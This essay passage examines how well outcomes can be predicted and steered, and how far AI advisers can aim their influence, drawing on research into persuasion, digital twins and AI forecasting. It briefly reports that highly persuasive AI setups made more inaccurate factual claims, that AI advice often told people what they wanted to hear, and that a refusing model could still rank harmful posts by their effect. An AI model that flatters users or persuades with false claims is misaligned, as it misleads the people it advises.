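In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalysed forecasts by 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies. On average, they expected a programme to add 2.5 gym visits a week, but the real increase was about one visit every six weeks. Their errors would have been much smaller if they had predicted that no programme would have any effect.

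Comparing the judges with a forecast of no effect is a little unfair, because that forecast can't help a gym choose a programme. An adviser can overestimate how well every option will work and still pick the best one. But the judges also failed to identify the most effective programmes, which suggests that exaggeration was not their only problem.

Bowen suggests that forecasters think about the message and forget everything else in a person's life. Someone who hears that she is "gritty" still has the same job and children, and it may still rain all month.

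### A case where experts did better

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that forecasts were more accurate for a much simpler task. Participants scored points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes, and the researchers motivated them in different ways. Some earned money for themselves, some earned it for charity, and some were paid after a delay. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results of three payment schemes and asked them to predict 15 other results.

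The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is mostly what an adviser needs to do when choosing between two options.

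Bowen, however, found that a simple method predicted the results at least as well as a typical expert. He drew straight lines between the three results the experts had seen, which assumes that people respond only to the rate of pay. For example, delaying payment by two weeks lowered scores by 25 points out of about 2,000. His method implied no change, while the experts predicted a drop of 71. This is compatible with DellaVigna and Pope's finding because they emphasised the average forecast, whereas Bowen scored individual ones.

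Averaging would have helped much less with the gym forecasts, because the average forecast was too high for all 53 programmes Bowen examined. The experts who forecast key-pressing also had an advantage that most advisers lack, since they had seen how the same kind of people behaved in the same task under three other conditions.

### Why experts expect too much

Experts may be this optimistic partly because of what they read. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. For the nudge units, the average increase was 1.39 points, according to slides from the National Academies.

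Nudges have smaller effects when governments use them on millions of people than in published academic trials, mostly because the published effects were too large to begin with. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70 percent of the gap comes from selective publication. Trials with large effects are more likely to appear in journals, and small trials are especially likely to show large effects by luck. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges.

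Experience may reduce this overestimation. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos reported that most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' results but that nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. But Bowen found that even people who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points on average. They seemed less biased than people who had run none, although the difference could be due to chance.

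Even an accurate result from one place may not hold in another. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines how substitution and people's existing motivation change a nudge's effect. Substitution might matter, for instance, if a reminder replaces one that people would have received anyway.

Researchers have extended megastudies to other problems. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* compares short online programmes for American adults. It also describes a megastudy with 689,693 participants in which two texts before a doctor's appointment raised vaccination rates by 5 percent, and another that tested 25 ways to reduce hostility between American political parties. Such studies let an organisation find out which of many options works best on average without relying on forecasts. They are less useful to an adviser whose client's problem is unlike any the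 studies covered.

### When risk is the right guide

If nobody has measured the effect of some kind of help and experts can't reliably guess it, a risk score may be the best guide available. The score works well when help reduces everyone's risk by roughly the same proportion. Suppose intensive tutoring prevents a quarter of dropouts in each of the college's four groups. It would prevent 175 dropouts among the students who have almost stopped attending, but only about 12 among those doing well. Ranking students by risk would therefore also rank them by how much they would benefit from tutoring.

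Knowing who is at risk is more likely to show who will benefit from intensive help than who will benefit from a text message. A student in serious trouble may need a lot of support before anything changes, and a student who is doing fine has little use for it.

Fairness may also be a reason to help the students at highest risk. A public college might think that it owes more to students whom schools have already failed, even if it could produce more graduates by helping others. Athey and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving extra weight to good outcomes for students with poor prospects. In the phone-call example, calling the highest-risk students prevents 10 dropouts instead of 100, so the college would have to value each of those 10 at least ten times as much.

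But a college with a duty to help these students doesn't have to do it by phoning them. Athey and colleagues also suggest using estimates of effects to find the people the current help doesn't work for, and then designing something better for them. A student who has taken a full-time job to pay the rent might stay if the college offered evening classes, and the college could try them for a term and see who comes.

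## If an outcome cannot be predicted, can it still be steered?

A college that tries evening classes for a term hopes to change how its students' lives turn out, although nobody can predict those lives with much accuracy. A simple argument suggests this hope is misplaced. To aim at an outcome, you have to know what your actions will do. But researchers with thousands of facts about each family could not predict the children's grades, and crowds given the same 48 songs made different ones popular. So people don't know what their actions will do, and their aim must be poor.

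### An old argument and the gap in it

Versions of this argument long predate the prediction contests. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why purposeful actions so often have consequences that nobody expected. He thought people may know too little, or may assume that what worked last time will work again. They may also want the immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, or believe that duty requires the act regardless of the consequences. Better forecasts would help people who know too little, but they wouldn't help those who refuse to consider the consequences.

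The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the future of whole societies is unpredictable too, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, summarises this argument.

Popper thought social scientists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. For example, an economist who has no idea how many people will smoke in 2060 can be fairly confident that a higher cigarette tax would reduce the number.

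To choose between two actions, a person needs to know only how their results would differ. The argument from unpredictability does not account for this kind of knowledge, since the contests measured how well people predict whole outcomes. Most of what the contestants failed to predict could be things that would have happened whichever action the person chose.

Someone could repair the argument by adding a separate claim, that people are also bad at predicting what difference an action will make. The judges who failed to pick the best gym programmes are evidence for this claim, but it is weakest where someone has run an experiment. A university that has tested its reminders knows roughly what effect they have, even if it knows little about what will become of its students.

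### Averaging over a million people

Suppose researchers give careers advice to a random half of two million people, and it raises the share who find a job within six months from 50 to 55 percent. In the whole population, 52.5 percent find one. A forecaster who knows who got the advice can predict 55 or 50 percent for each person instead of 52.5, which is a shift of only 2.5 points. Her R² is:

0.025² ÷ (0.525 × 0.475) ≈ 0.0025

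The advice therefore explains about 0.25 percent of the variance between people, a twelfth of the median score for the 484 outcomes in the Fragile Families data. Yet it gets about 50,000 more people into work.

Luck hardly affects that total. If n people each succeed independently with probability p, the number of successes typically differs from n × p by about √(n × p × (1 − p)).

| People advised | Average extra successes | Typical variation from chance |
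|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 500 |

The gain grows in proportion to the number of people, while the variation grows only with the square root of that number. An adviser with 100 clients could easily see fewer of them find work in a given year than normally would without her, but with a million clients this practically never happens.

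The calculation assumes that people succeed or fail independently, but a recession lowers everyone's chances at once. If good and bad years typically move those chances by 5 percentage points, the number of successes among the million will vary by about 50,000 instead of 500. Advising more people won't make the gain stand out from this variation, because both grow at the same rate.

But a recession affects people with and without the advice. If the advice still adds 5 points in a bad year, it still gets 50,000 more people into work, even though the adviser can no longer forecast the total.

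Competition for jobs is a more serious problem. If employers have a fixed number of vacancies, some of the advised people will take jobs that others would have got. Comparing the two halves would then exaggerate how much the advice helped the whole population.

Social influence can also stop errors from averaging out. In the urn model, each listener tends to choose whichever of two identical songs is ahead. If a promoter gives one song a second download before anyone arrives, its chance of finishing ahead rises from 50 to about 75 percent. That chance is about the same for an audience of a thousand or a billion, because later listeners copy early choices instead of cancelling them out.

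If the promoter did the same thing in 1,000 towns whose listeners never influenced one another, her song would finish ahead in about 750 of them, typically give or take 14. She could predict that total much more reliably than the result in any particular town.

### Correcting course along the way

Someone who can act repeatedly and see the results may not need a forecast. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a quantity moves up or down by 1 at each step. After 100 steps, it will typically be about 10 away from where it started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If someone checks it after every step and moves it back to the start, it will never be more than 1 away. The coin tosses are still unpredictable, but their effects no longer build up.

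The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby analysed this kind of control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One of his examples is a water bath with a thermostat. If someone puts a cold flask in the bath, the thermostat can't react until the water starts to cool. It detects disturbances only through the errors they cause, so it can't keep the temperature perfectly constant. But it can prevent large errors by responding to small ones.

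An adviser rarely has as much control as a thermostat. Some variations on the coin-toss example show how much different handicaps matter.

| Correction at each step | Typical distance from the target after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The whole gap | 1 |
| A tenth of the gap | 2.3 |
| The whole gap, using readings that are typically off by 3 | 3.2 |
| The whole gap as it was one step earlier | 8.2 |

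Weak corrections work surprisingly well if they are repeated. Removing a tenth of the gap each time eliminates more than three-quarters of the spread. This is encouraging for a teacher who has a little influence on a pupil every week.

Poor information is more harmful, partly because the person making the corrections treats errors in her readings as real gaps. If she corrected only a quarter of the apparent gap, the typical distance would fall from 3.2 to 1.9. If she never learned the results, she could do no better than leave the quantity alone.

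Delay can make feedback almost useless. In a shower with slow pipes, people can scald themselves by turning up the heat again and again while the water is still cold. In the coin-toss example, correcting the gap as it was two steps earlier produces swings that keep growing, which is worse than doing nothing. Someone who keeps track of the corrections she has already made can avoid this. She can keep the typical distance to 1.4 when her news is one step late, and to 5 when it is 24 steps late.

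A school counsellor who sees a pupil every term gets fairly quick feedback on attendance and grades. A careers adviser may not learn for ten years, if ever, whether she recommended the right profession, and by then her client may be unable to start again. Feedback is useful only while something can still be corrected, so it helps much more with study habits than with a decision to emigrate.

Popper similarly recommended that political reformers make small changes and compare the results with what they had expected. If a government changes everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which result, and its mistakes are harder to undo.

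### When a forecast changes the outcome

Public forecasts create another kind of feedback, because people react to them. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Merton made a related point about Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer, suggesting that socialist campaigning had helped to slow this trend by encouraging workers to organise.

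In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Their proof requires that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Suppose 80 percent of drivers would use a bridge if the forecast said it would be empty, and each additional point in the forecast puts off 0.6 percent of drivers:

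share who use the bridge = 0.8 − 0.6 × forecast share

If the forecaster publishes 80 percent, only 32 percent of drivers come. If she publishes 50 percent, exactly 50 percent do.

She can find the right forecast without knowing the formula. If she publishes 80 percent on the first day and the previous day's result on each day after that, her forecasts will be 80, 32, 61 and 44 percent, and her errors will shrink towards zero. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, the errors would grow instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine learning, where companies regularly retrain models on data that the previous version influenced. Under certain mathematical conditions, the model converges if people's reactions are weak enough.

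*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* drops the requirement of no sudden jumps by letting the forecaster choose partly at random. Suppose every driver uses the bridge when the forecast is below 50 percent, and no driver uses it otherwise. No single forecast can be right. But if she publishes 49.9 percent on half the days and 50 percent on the others, her forecasts will match the results almost exactly on average. They would be useless to a driver, since the bridge would be either empty or jammed on any given day.

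Even a useful and accurate forecast may not lead to a good outcome. Suppose teachers at a school give more help to pupils whom they expect to graduate. If the school forecasts a 90 percent chance of graduating for every pupil, 90 percent graduate. If it forecasts 50 percent, 50 percent graduate, and if it forecasts 10 percent, 10 percent do. Each forecast comes true. The 90 and 10 percent forecasts have the same average squared error, 0.09, while the 50 percent forecast has an error of 0.25.

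A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore avoid the 50 percent forecast, but would have no reason to prefer the school where nearly everyone graduates to the one where nearly everyone fails. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, similarly distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to push people towards a particular outcome.

To choose the best forecast, the school would have to know what each one would lead to. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention with causal effects of its own. It gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose price estimates influence what houses sell for. If a school has always forecast a 50 percent chance for its pupils, its records appear to confirm that forecast, but they don't show what a different forecast would have led to.

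### Changing the setting in which people choose

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate what a video site gains by learning viewers' tastes from what it gains by steering viewers towards more predictable habits. They split a model's error after launch into two parts:

error after launch = error on existing data + (error after launch − error on existing data)

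Suppose a new model has an average error of 0.20 on data the site already has. Once the site starts using the model, its recommendations change what people watch, and the error falls to 0.12. The first term, the result of learning, is 0.20, and the second, the result of steering, is −0.08.

How much a company can gain by steering depends on how much it can change people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power:

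P = the largest value, over all actions f the company could take, of the average of E[dist(z, z_f)]

Here z is what a person does now, z_f is what she would do if the company took action f, and dist measures the difference between them, for example in minutes of viewing. The average is over all users. If P is low, the company can do little better than learn from its existing data.

An investigator can show that P is at least a certain size by measuring the effect of any one action, such as moving a video up the page. She doesn't have to model the market or know what the company wants. She can therefore measure a company's influence even in a market too complicated to predict.

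Hardt and colleagues present P as a measure of the ability to steer, but it includes influence that nobody directed. Suppose a change to the site makes half the viewers watch ten minutes more each day and the other half ten minutes less. The average size of the change is ten minutes, even though total viewing stays the same and the company may not have known who would react which way. A company needs performative power to steer its users, but even a great deal of it may not be enough to steer them where the company wants.

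This power also depends on whether people can switch to another company. In the theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power if it can treat each user differently. When companies offer interchangeable services, having two of them can be enough to reduce each company's power to zero.

Ashby uses flypaper as an example of control that works by changing the setting. Nobody can predict where a fly will go next. But if each fly has a 2 percent chance per minute of landing on the paper and can't leave once it lands, about 87 percent of the flies will be stuck within 100 minutes, whatever paths they take.

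Changing the setting in which people act can steer an outcome without predicting what each person will do, though people can usually opt out. For example, a college might enrol students for the next year automatically unless they object, without knowing which of them would have lost the form or forgotten the deadline. This would probably keep many students who meant to come back, but it wouldn't help those who can't afford the fees. Changing the setting works best when people have no strong reason to resist the result and whoever makes the change can keep it in place.

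### Aims with many paths to them

Some actions protect against so many problems that nobody has to predict which will occur. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to watch his opponent and parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it from many kinds of blow. Savings are a little like the shell, because an adviser can recommend them without knowing whether her client will lose his job or need a new boiler.

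Ashby also worked out a limit on what someone can achieve by responding to each problem separately, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose nine different problems can arise, the adviser has three possible responses, and no response leads to the same result for two different problems. However well she chooses, the nine problems will lead to at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different results, so she can't always get the one she wants. Three responses may be enough if each leads to the same result for three of the problems.

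He concluded from this law that Hitler, as a regulator, had no more control over Germany than one man's capacity allowed, though he added that this still had to be tested. The claim seems too strong, because one order can have the same effect in thousands of different situations, which partly makes up for a dictator's limited capacity. But Hitler could not have adjusted his orders to the circumstances of every person in the country.

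A broad aim is also easier to achieve than a narrow one. Suppose a student applies for ten jobs and has an independent 20 percent chance of getting each. His chance of getting the hospital laboratory job is 20 percent, but his chance of getting at least one job is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. An adviser who wants him to have a job by the summer will probably succeed, even though she can't predict which job it will be.

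This works only if the chances don't all depend on the same thing. If all ten jobs are at hospitals and the government freezes hospital budgets, he may get no offers at all. Applying to different kinds of employer would help, and the adviser can suggest it without predicting a freeze.

### Which aims are out of reach?

The limits on prediction hamper an adviser most when she wants one particular person to have a particular life decades from now. Luck can't average out over a single person, and the results may come too late for her to correct anything. The effect she intends also tends to shrink with every step between the advice and the outcome.

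Suppose an adviser wants a student to move abroad. Her advice raises his chance of taking a certain job by 20 percentage points, taking the job raises his chance of finding a business partner by 20 points, and having that partner raises his chance of moving abroad by 20 points. If the advice can lead to the move only through these steps, it raises his chance of moving by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percentage points.

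She could do better by staying in touch and aiming at one near outcome at a time than by trying to set his whole course with a single remark. After he takes the job, she can help him look for a partner, and if he finds none, she can suggest another route abroad. But she would need years of his attention, and he would have to keep wanting what she wanted for him.

Choosing a hit in advance is hard for similar reasons. Suppose 48 songs are equally likely to become the most popular, and a record company triples the odds of one song by promoting it. That song's chance rises from about 2 percent to 6 percent, so another song will still probably be the most popular.

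Other aims remain possible even though individual outcomes are unpredictable. A university can raise its graduation rate, a teacher can keep a pupil from falling far behind, and an adviser can help someone find one of many suitable jobs. The careers advisers in the earlier example could aim to get 50,000 more people into work and come very close, although they could never find out which people they had helped.

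## How far can AI advisers aim their influence?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week, far more than a human careers adviser could meet in a lifetime. Some of them act on the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

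AI advice already influences people, but to aim that influence, someone has to know beforehand, or find out quickly, which advice will move people in the intended direction. Most of the evidence concerns political opinions, because an experimenter can choose an opinion in advance and test whether an AI can persuade people of it.

### Moving opinions in a chosen direction

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers chose which side the model argued for on each of 707 issues, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

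On average across conditions, the conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chosen side. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and training them on data that also included age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point. Instructing a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

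The researchers also tested whether predicting the effect of each reply would make the models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is steering in the strict sense, since the system chose each reply for its expected result. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models but only 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

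The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. However, about 30 percent of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. They may have been less accurate because they made so many claims. When one model was told to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

### AI against champion debaters

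In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare. They also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The top persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

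| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They put more facts in their messages afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

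Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So the models don't seem to choose arguments better than champion debaters do.

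These were text chats between strangers, and the participants were paid. Outside a survey, many people would leave long before 14 minutes, the median length of these chats. A doctor or a friend might also be more persuasive than a debater or an AI.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If the effects had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month of the 2025 study, almost nothing would have been left. Some of the change may therefore be lasting, though the two studies used different models and people.

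### From opinions to actions

An adviser usually wants someone to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed a real petition with their name and email address. The 14,779 participants talked to an AI about one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, or about something non-political. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

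The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the eight strategies, the effects on opinions and on signing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18, though with so few strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, the result for information alone suggests that anyone who judges advice by how much it changes opinions may misjudge which advice changes behaviour.

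The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore talk to its supporters, even if tailoring the message to each of them would add little.

The 2026 comparison with experts included a test with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to the AI gave 21p more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

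Fading influence matters less for a single act than for a habit. A charity can spend a donation even if the donor has forgotten why she gave it, and a student who applies for a job on an AI's advice may get it after his enthusiasm has worn off. Retraining as a nurse takes years of continued effort, so one conversation is much less likely to be enough.

None of these experiments tracked what the actions led to, such as whether a petition changed a law or whether someone's life went better. An AI could have a large influence on such consequences, but nobody has shown that it can aim that influence.

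### Predicting the average effect of advice

An adviser that could predict the effects of its advice wouldn't need to test each piece of advice with an experiment. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. They gave it descriptions of imaginary Americans and had it answer the survey as each person would after reading one of the experiment's messages. The difference in average answers between messages was the predicted treatment effect.

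The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. If both follow bell curves, the model would pick the larger of two effects about 82 percent of the time. Choosing between two messages in the same experiment may be harder, because the correlation also reflects how well the model predicts which experiments had large effects.

The study has since appeared in Nature with more data. GPT-4 did about as well as the combined forecasts of a group of people, including on experiments not yet published when its training ended. On 606 effects from megastudies, its predictions correlated less strongly with the results, but at a level similar to expert forecasters' predictions. Matching experts is less impressive given how badly experts predicted which gym programmes would work.

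Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't measure this error. If three messages raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. A health agency relying on the model would choose the best message, but could pay for a campaign that isn't worth the money.

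In other settings the predictions are too small, so halving every prediction would not solve the problem. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which a small language model predicted how many people would click on different news headlines and recovered only 39 percent of the real effect. An adviser can't tell which correction to use without a trial on real people.

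Experiments in ordinary life are harder to predict than surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method was almost always wrong about 18 percent of the conclusions it tried to predict, and that it did poorly on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. More training on real behaviour helps. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. For studies not used in training, its predictions came 36 percent closer to the pattern of people's answers.

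Even rough predictions of average effects can help someone pursue a harmful outcome. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank existing ones by their likely effect.

### Predicting one person's answers

Some companies sell "digital twins", which are language models given information about a real person so that they answer as that person would. If twins worked well, an AI could test ten pieces of advice on a client's twin and give the client the best one.

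Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins of 1,784 Americans in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, finances and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of possible answers and subtracting the result from 1. They also measured how well the differences between the twins' answers matched the differences between people.

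| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers get. The correlation, 0.197, is more informative. A model with that correlation could explain about 4 percent of the variance between people, close to the median R² of 0.03 in the Fragile Families data. In predicting which of two people would agree more with a statement, it would be right about 56 percent of the time.

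The twins were not much better at averages. The researchers estimated that the average answer of all the twins was about as close to the truth as the average answer of ten real people. This is compatible with GPT-4's success with experiments, because a model that rates every message 10 points too high still gets the differences between messages right.

Earlier results looked much better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a study by Park and colleagues in which twins built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 86 percent as consistently as the people did when asked again. But Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated its correlations across each person's answers to different questions. A twin can score well on that measure by predicting that nearly everyone prefers holidays to tax returns, but an adviser who has to tell clients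 apart needs to know who likes holidays more than other people do.

Twins can do better on narrow tasks. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) found that twins beat other models at predicting how individuals would rate messages about giving up smoking. The twins had each person's earlier ratings of such messages, and past answers to the same kind of question are often the best guide to the next one. However, someone who rates a message highly may still keep smoking.

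The twins' weakness may help explain why tailoring added so little to political persuasion. Models may have too little information about a person to predict which argument would work on her. Alternatively, people may respond to arguments in much the same way, so knowing more about them would help little. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, anyone who wants to influence a crowd could use a single approach on nearly everybody.

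### Forecasting public events

AI has improved faster at forecasting the news. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would overtake the platform's wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants forecast events that would be settled by September, and the organisers scored them on the gap between forecast and outcome. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* reports that the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether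 a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship.

The Cup is an imperfect comparison of humans and machines. Its human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, so some may not have worked very hard. With hundreds of entrants, luck also affects who wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark.

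Some AI forecasters have also made money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is hard to do by luck alone, but similar attempts that failed would not have been reported.

These successes are less useful to a personal adviser than they appear. AI forecasters do well partly because they can read so much. Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. An adviser has no comparable published sources on whether a neighbour will keep getting Lola ready for school. Startups also offer forecasts of how a Shakira song will do in the charts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Those forecasts can draw on Shakira's long record of hits, but there was no such record for the 48 unknown songs in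 MusicLab.

An adviser also has to predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

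Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not give the treatment effect. Suppose 90 percent of people who retrain as nurses have a job five years later, compared with 70 percent of similar workers who don't. If people who choose to retrain are more determined than others, retraining itself may account for much less than the 20-point difference.

### Is there much room above human skill?

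In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in both tasks is irreducible and that skilled people already perform close to the limit.

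People who expect more from AI can point to how often skilled forecasters have been outdone. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters, the best human forecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The regular forecasters had evidently not reached the limit of what can be predicted, and the superforecasters may not have either. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, though its author had doubted a year earlier that language models were the right tool. An AI can do a week of such analysis in half an hour. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that people who extrapolate from past progress had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

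The forecasting results so far fit both views, because AI would match skilled humans whether it then stopped improving at the human limit or went on to surpass them. The next few years should be more informative, though the comparison is getting harder because top human forecasters now use AI themselves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's lead will stay small even as the models improve at other tasks.

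The persuasion results are stronger evidence against the general idea that trained people are near the limit. An AI that moves opinions by 13 points when champion debaters manage 8 has a meaningful advantage. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and they had already objected that participants in many persuasion tests have little or nothing to lose. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice, and giving a well-known charity part of an unexpected £1 requires little. Nobody in these experiments had to give up savings or a job, so the prediction remains largely untested.

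When the AI was limited to human speed, it tied with the champion debaters. This also supports part of the argument that persuasion has a limit, because the champions may be close to the most persuasive that each message can be. In practice, though, an AI doesn't have to write at human speed.

### One adviser with millions of clients

A school counsellor might see 200 pupils. If she gave half of them one kind of advice and half another, and about half of all pupils followed the advice they got, she could measure the difference between the two groups' rates only to within about 14 percentage points. A company whose chatbot advises a million people could run the same experiment and measure the difference to within 0.2 points. It could therefore find improvements too small for any human adviser to notice, keep the better advice, and try again the next day, all without accurate forecasts or an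 understanding of any individual user.

But the quick feedback covers only what users type. By the time a career change has succeeded or failed, the company will probably have replaced the model. A school counsellor has far fewer cases, but she finds out whether her pupils passed. If the company judges advice by how pleased people are at the end of a chat, its models will get better at pleasing them. *Tailored to you* cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which AI advice told people what they wanted to hear more often than human advice did.

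Giving everyone the same advice also concentrates the risk of being wrong. Suppose a piece of advice is equally likely to raise employment among those who get it by 2 percentage points or lower it by 1. If 10,000 advisers each give 100 clients different advice with these odds, their mistakes largely cancel out, and about 5,000 more people will find work, typically give or take 150, leaving aside luck in the clients' own lives. If one AI gives the same advice to all million people, the average gain is the same, but there is an even chance that 10,000 fewer people will find work instead of 20,000 more. The company could avoid much of this risk by first testing the advice on a small group, provided it waits long enough to see who finds work.

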